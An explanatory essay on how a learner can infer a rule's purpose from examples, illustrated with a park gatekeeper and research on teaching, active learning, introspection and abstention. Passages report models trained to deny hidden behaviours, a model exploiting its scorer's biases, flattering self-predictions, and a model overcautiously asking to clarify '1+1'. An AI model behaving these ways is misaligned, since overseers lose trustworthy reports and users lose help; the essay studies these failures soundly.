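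A class recording from MIT OpenCourseWare explains the method with lamps. After a series of blue lamps, the program's description allows blue but doesn't require it. If the program is then shown a red lamp that is otherwise the same but is labelled a near miss, it can make blue a requirement.

The single difference matters because nothing else can explain the change of label. If the developer had instead used a silent ice-cream van, 10011, which differs from the delivery van in both noise and danger, the label "complies" would have left 25 possible rules, including "ban noisy things" and "ban dangerous things". The learner couldn't have determined which difference changed the label.

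### How few cases a teacher needs

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) studies how many examples a helpful teacher needs. Given a list of candidate rules, the teaching dimension of one rule is the smallest number of labelled cases that together fit that rule and no other on the list. The teaching dimension of the whole list is the number for the rule that needs the most cases.

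Two cases are enough to teach "ban dangerous things". The ice-cream van complies, which shows that a ban requires danger, and people practising archery (00100) violate the rule, which shows that a ban requires nothing else. The hardest rules on the list need five cases. One of these rules bans only what has all five features, so the teacher has to show a near miss for each feature.

A rule that applies only when several conditions all hold is called a conjunction. If r of the n features matter to it, its teaching dimension is

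min(r + 2, n + 1)

as *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* reports from Goldman and Kearns's work. The park's rules need one case fewer than this because a conjunction in general can also require a feature to be absent, which none of the 57 rules does.

### Letting the learner choose the question

In active learning, the learner chooses which cases a person should label. One procedure is to keep every rule that fits the labels so far, find the unlabelled case that divides those rules most evenly, ask for its label, discard the rules that conflict with the label, and repeat. For the park, the memorial truck is a good first case to ask about because it divides the 57 rules into 25 and 32, and no other case divides them more evenly.

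Five yes-or-no answers can form only 2⁵ = 32 different patterns, so a learner needs at least six answers in the worst case to identify one of 57 rules. A teacher can convey some of the rules with two labelled cases because she already knows the rule and can choose cases to suit it.

*A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares random cases, cases chosen by the learner and cases chosen by a teacher for finding a threshold. Suppose the council bans everything above some noise limit between 0 and 128 decibels. With n randomly chosen cases, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so finding the limit to within a decibel takes on the order of a hundred cases. A learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining range needs seven. A teacher who knows the limit needs two, one just below it and one just above.

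These savings depend on how limited the set of candidates is. If a rule may give any verdict on any combination of the five features, the learner has to query all 30 unlabelled combinations, whatever order it chooses.

### Someone has to know the answer

Whoever labels the radio must already know whether the council wants quiet. A system can learn a rule's purpose from labels on divergent cases, but only to the extent that the labellers know the purpose and agree on it.

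Labelling mistakes are also a bigger problem here than with vans and walkers, which few people mislabel. Suppose each labeller gives the council's own answer 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that six labels are all correct is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, and a learner that discards any rule that contradicts a label will discard the council's rule at the first mistake. Asking several people about each case helps against careless errors, but not if they all believe the council is worried about noise when it is worried about the reservoir.

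People who label data for language models already face this problem. *Mind the Gap* (2026), citing work by Buyl and colleagues, notes that annotators have a lot of discretion because they must arbitrate between principles that conflict or give too little guidance. If a developer sends the radio case to fifty annotators without telling them what the ban is for, their labels will reflect what they think parks are for. The council should decide the case itself and ideally give its reason, since a reason can rule out further candidate purposes.

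### A test that separates the candidates

Testing is easier in one respect, because the developer can find out which purpose her gatekeeper follows without knowing which one is right. She only needs to know what each candidate purpose implies. For example, she could test for three rules with the following cases.

| Rule | Memorial truck | Archers | Loud radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban vehicles | Out | In | In |
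| Ban dangerous things | In | Out | In |
| Ban noisy things | In | In | Out |

Each of the three rules gives a different row. Three verdicts can form eight rows, so a gatekeeper that produces one of the other five isn't following any of these rules. She should also write many versions of each case, varying the wording and incidental details. Otherwise a gatekeeper that reacts to the word "truck" could appear to understand something about vehicles.

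Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran a large test of this kind. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of opening and closing brackets, using two rules. The first rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second also requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it has opened. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, which excluded strings such as ")(" that satisfy only the first.

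All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on held-out strings of the kind they were trained on. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the counting rule implies, while 28 rejected at least 90 per cent, as the nesting rule implies. The rest rejected some, but fewer than 90 per cent.

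Eighteen of the networks in between, all with a single layer, rejected about 55 per cent of the strings. They were very consistently following another rule, which was to accept a string if it began with an opening bracket, and about 55 per cent of the test strings began with a closing one. They couldn't have been using that shortcut alone on familiar strings, because it would have given many wrong answers there. The rejection rate alone could be mistaken for indecision between the other two rules. The developer should therefore look at which cases her gatekeeper gets "wrong" as well as how many.

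Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a model to leave out five ingredients, including butter and garlic, when it wrote recipes. The share of dishes for which it avoided all five rose from 4 to about 90 per cent. But the training was consistent with two rules, "don't cook with butter" and "don't mention butter". They differ when the model is asked what a professional chef would put in a traditional dish, because only the second forbids naming butter in the answer. Before training, the model named at least one of the five ingredients for 93 per cent of dishes. Versions trained on example recipes did so for 36 per cent, and versions trained by reward for 14 per cent.

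Agarwal then tried to fix this by rewarding the model for leaving the ingredients out of its own recipes and for including them when it described a chef's. The model ended up including them almost everywhere, and avoided all five in only about 3 per cent of its own dishes. Divergent cases can give a learner the information it needs, but training may still fail to use it. These results come from one small model.

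### Asking the model what its rule is

Asking the gatekeeper what the ban is for would be simpler, but early results from this approach were poor. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 often named the right part of the input but stated the wrong rule. When the rule was that a text must not contain the word "suffix", the model's explanation was that the text contains "suffix" and a word starting with "s".

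More recent models write much better explanations, but those explanations do not necessarily describe the models themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the predictions with measured behaviour. They used nine evaluations and twelve model configurations, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with and without reasoning.

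When the models had only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour averaged 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they had the exact test questions. But when the researchers asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The average behaviour of the other models was a better predictor than either, at 0.53. Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. A developer who asks her gatekeeper about the memorial may therefore learn mostly what AI systems in general would do, when she wants to know whether her own training has made this one different.

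Asking a model about particular cases may work better than asking it for the rule. When Agarwal asked his trained models to list the ingredients they would avoid, they named even fewer of the five than the untrained model did. When he asked what they would use in a given dish, their answers correctly predicted 87.8 per cent of their later choices about the five ingredients, compared with 77.4 per cent for guesses based on how often each ingredient was usually left out.

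Model size may matter too. In an experiment reported in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models to make decisions according to randomly generated preferences, then asked them what those preferences were. A model with 32 billion parameters described them fairly accurately without any training in self-description. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters made the decisions well, but their descriptions scored below zero for accuracy.

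Researchers can also train models to give better reports. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, implanted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. On 56 other models trained to deny their hidden behaviours, an investigating agent identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time with the adapter, compared with 53 per cent with the next best tool.

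They also tried the adapter on a model trained to exploit the biases of the automated scorer used in its training. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 specific behaviours but never the aim they all served. In the park example, this would be like a gatekeeper that correctly reports turning away vans and motorcycles but never mentions safety.

These adapters also produce false reports. Kutsyk and Zieliński's newer version (*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, 2026) detected all seven behaviours they had implanted and roughly halved the rate of false reports. It requires the model's fine-tuning data, which the gatekeeper's developer would have.

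### Looking inside for the rule

Researchers can also look for signs of a rule in a network's internal activity. In the bracket experiment, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much each position in the text contributes to the next stage of processing. In some networks, a head reliably distinguished the positions where more brackets had closed than opened, even on familiar strings.

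Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96 per cent later favoured the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. These made up 68 per cent of all the networks that favoured it. A developer could therefore, in principle, use a network's activity on clear cases as a warning of how it will treat divergent ones. But the researchers learned what to look for by training many networks and checking what each one did on the divergent cases. A developer with one large gatekeeper doesn't have a set of networks to compare in this way.

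A feature that predicts a network's behaviour is not necessarily part of the mechanism that produces it. When the researchers disabled attention patterns in networks with one common type of these heads, the networks followed the nesting rule more often. The heads predicted that a network would follow the rule, but apparently made it less likely to do so. They might still help someone predict a system's verdicts, but they would be weak evidence that the system represents a purpose and uses it to reach those verdicts.

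Agarwal's result was less encouraging. He trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict which ingredients the model would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8 per cent of the time, only 6.4 percentage points better than guessing from base rates and worse than asking the model about the dish.

### Acting on agreement and asking about the rest

A gatekeeper could keep the whole version space instead of settling on one purpose. It would decide a case itself when all the rules in the space agree, and otherwise ask the council. Its own decisions would then match the council's rule, as long as that rule is in the space.

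After seeing only the van and the walkers, this gatekeeper would have to ask about 30 of the 32 combinations. Once it has also seen the blanket, the archers and the other three clear cases added earlier, five rules remain, and they disagree about only 16 combinations, including the memorial. If the council answers that the memorial may stay, the gatekeeper can drop two more rules and will have fewer questions to ask later.

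A neural network does not keep such a list of rules. A common substitute is to train several networks from different random seeds and compare their outputs, but the networks may all learn the same easy pattern. Even if they differ, their differences may not cover the purposes that matter.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, deliberately trained classifiers to differ. Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several output parts, called heads (unrelated to attention heads), each of which gives its own verdict. All the heads must fit the labelled cases, but training also pushes them to give statistically independent verdicts on a second set of unlabelled cases. If f₁, …, f_N are the heads, the total error is

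Σ L_label(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(fᵢ)

The first term is the usual error on the labels. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads, which measures how much information one head's prediction gives about the other's. The third discourages a head from making nearly the same prediction for every case. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

The researchers used independence because two heads that always contradict each other could be relying on the same feature. If one head banned everything noisy and the other everything quiet, both would depend on noise and not on danger.

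To choose between the heads, they then ranked the unlabelled cases by how much the heads disagreed, asked for the labels of the top few, and kept the head that got the most right. In one experiment, every training photograph of a waterbird had water in the background and every photograph of a landbird had land, so a classifier could use either the bird or the background. With two heads and 16 extra labels, DivDis was 82.4 per cent accurate on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Two separately trained networks combined in the ordinary way reached 34.8 per cent, and using the extra labels to choose between two such networks raised this only to 36.0 per cent, apparently because neither had learned to rely on the bird.

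DivDis needs unlabelled cases that include the divergent ones, such as waterbirds on land. The park developer can use the disputed cases she removed from her training set, even before anyone agrees on their labels. The method worked less well on photographs of celebrities' faces, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0 per cent. A competing method reached 81.1 per cent when the researchers could tune that method with extra information about the groups.

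Lee and colleagues used disagreement to choose one head and then discarded the others. A gatekeeper could instead keep several heads and defer whenever they disagree, but Lee and colleagues' results don't show how well this would work.

### Training a model to abstain

Another approach is to reward a single model for declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and c for abstaining, where c is between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p on average, so the model should answer only when p is greater than c.

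One of the Bayesian learners described earlier gave a 14 per cent probability that the memorial must stay out. Admitting the truck would therefore be right with probability 0.86, so this learner would decide for itself if c were 0.8 and ask if c were 0.9. The learner that put the probability at 71 per cent would ask in both cases. Whether a learner defers thus depends on the weights it started with, whereas the gatekeeper that acts only on complete agreement ignores those weights and asks more often.

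This reward is hard to use with ordinary reinforcement learning. In a maze where an agent could reach a difficult goal or retreat to a safe square, every tested reward of 0.3 or more for retreating produced an agent that always retreated. Once a model almost always makes the same choice, it rarely tries anything else, so training has little to correct it with. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise

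(1 − c) log P(correct) + c log P(not wrong)

The logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so a model that has almost stopped giving correct answers remains under strong pressure. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent and correct answers by 3.1 percentage points. If the model answered every problem at the least cautious setting, it must have declined about 73 per cent of them at the most cautious one.

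In the park example, this training would fail if it used only clear cases. A gatekeeper that classifies every van and walker correctly receives a reward of 1 each time it answers and less whenever it abstains, so it learns never to abstain. Its training must also include cases it sometimes gets wrong, and someone has to supply the correct answers to those.

A difficult mathematics problem also differs from an ambiguous rule because it has an answer that the model fails to find. Questions with missing information are a closer comparison. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested models on questions that included school arithmetic with one necessary number removed. Reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters recognised unanswerable questions less reliably than people did. The models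 often identified the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning. A reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point improved abstention by 14.7 per cent on average in the smaller models the researchers tried it on.

Even this is easier than the gatekeeper's problem, since a reader can see that a number is missing. A system that has already settled on one purpose has no sign that anything is missing from "no vehicles in the park". It has to keep the other purposes in consideration to detect a question.

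Under the standards of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests for abstention, a model can count as abstaining when it recognises that a question is ambiguous and answers it under each interpretation. The gatekeeper could reply that the truck may stay if the ban is about safety but not if it is about the look of the park. The council would then know that it had to decide which purpose the ban serves.

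### Too many questions, or none

Each question takes up someone's time, and a gatekeeper that asks about every pram and kite is of little use. Training can make a system ask too often, as it did with the Gemini model that learned to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?" The developer can reduce the number of questions by storing the answers, asking first about the cases that eliminate the most rules, and dropping purposes that nobody takes seriously. But if she drops the council's real purpose, she loses the guarantee that the gatekeeper will make no mistakes when it acts alone.

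Disagreement between separately developed models can help her find good questions to start with. Zhang and colleagues found such disagreement where a model spec contradicted itself, and they suggest that developers clarify their specs by starting with the scenarios on which models disagree most. Some questions, like the one about the electric toy car, will have no answer yet, and the council will have to make a decision it had put off.

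A gatekeeper that asks too much at least shows its uncertainty. It fails more seriously when every purpose it has kept gives the same wrong verdict, because then it doesn't ask at all. Suppose someone brings a bronze statue weighing several tonnes. The statue isn't a vehicle, makes no noise or fumes and poses no obvious danger to anyone, but it takes up ground, so its code is 00001, the same as the picnic blanket's. Every rule that fits the blanket's label therefore admits the statue. If the council's real concern is the roof of the reservoir, all of those rules are wrong, and training more heads on the same five features would not help. The developer could discover the mistake only by having someone check a sample of the cases on which the gatekeeper was certain.
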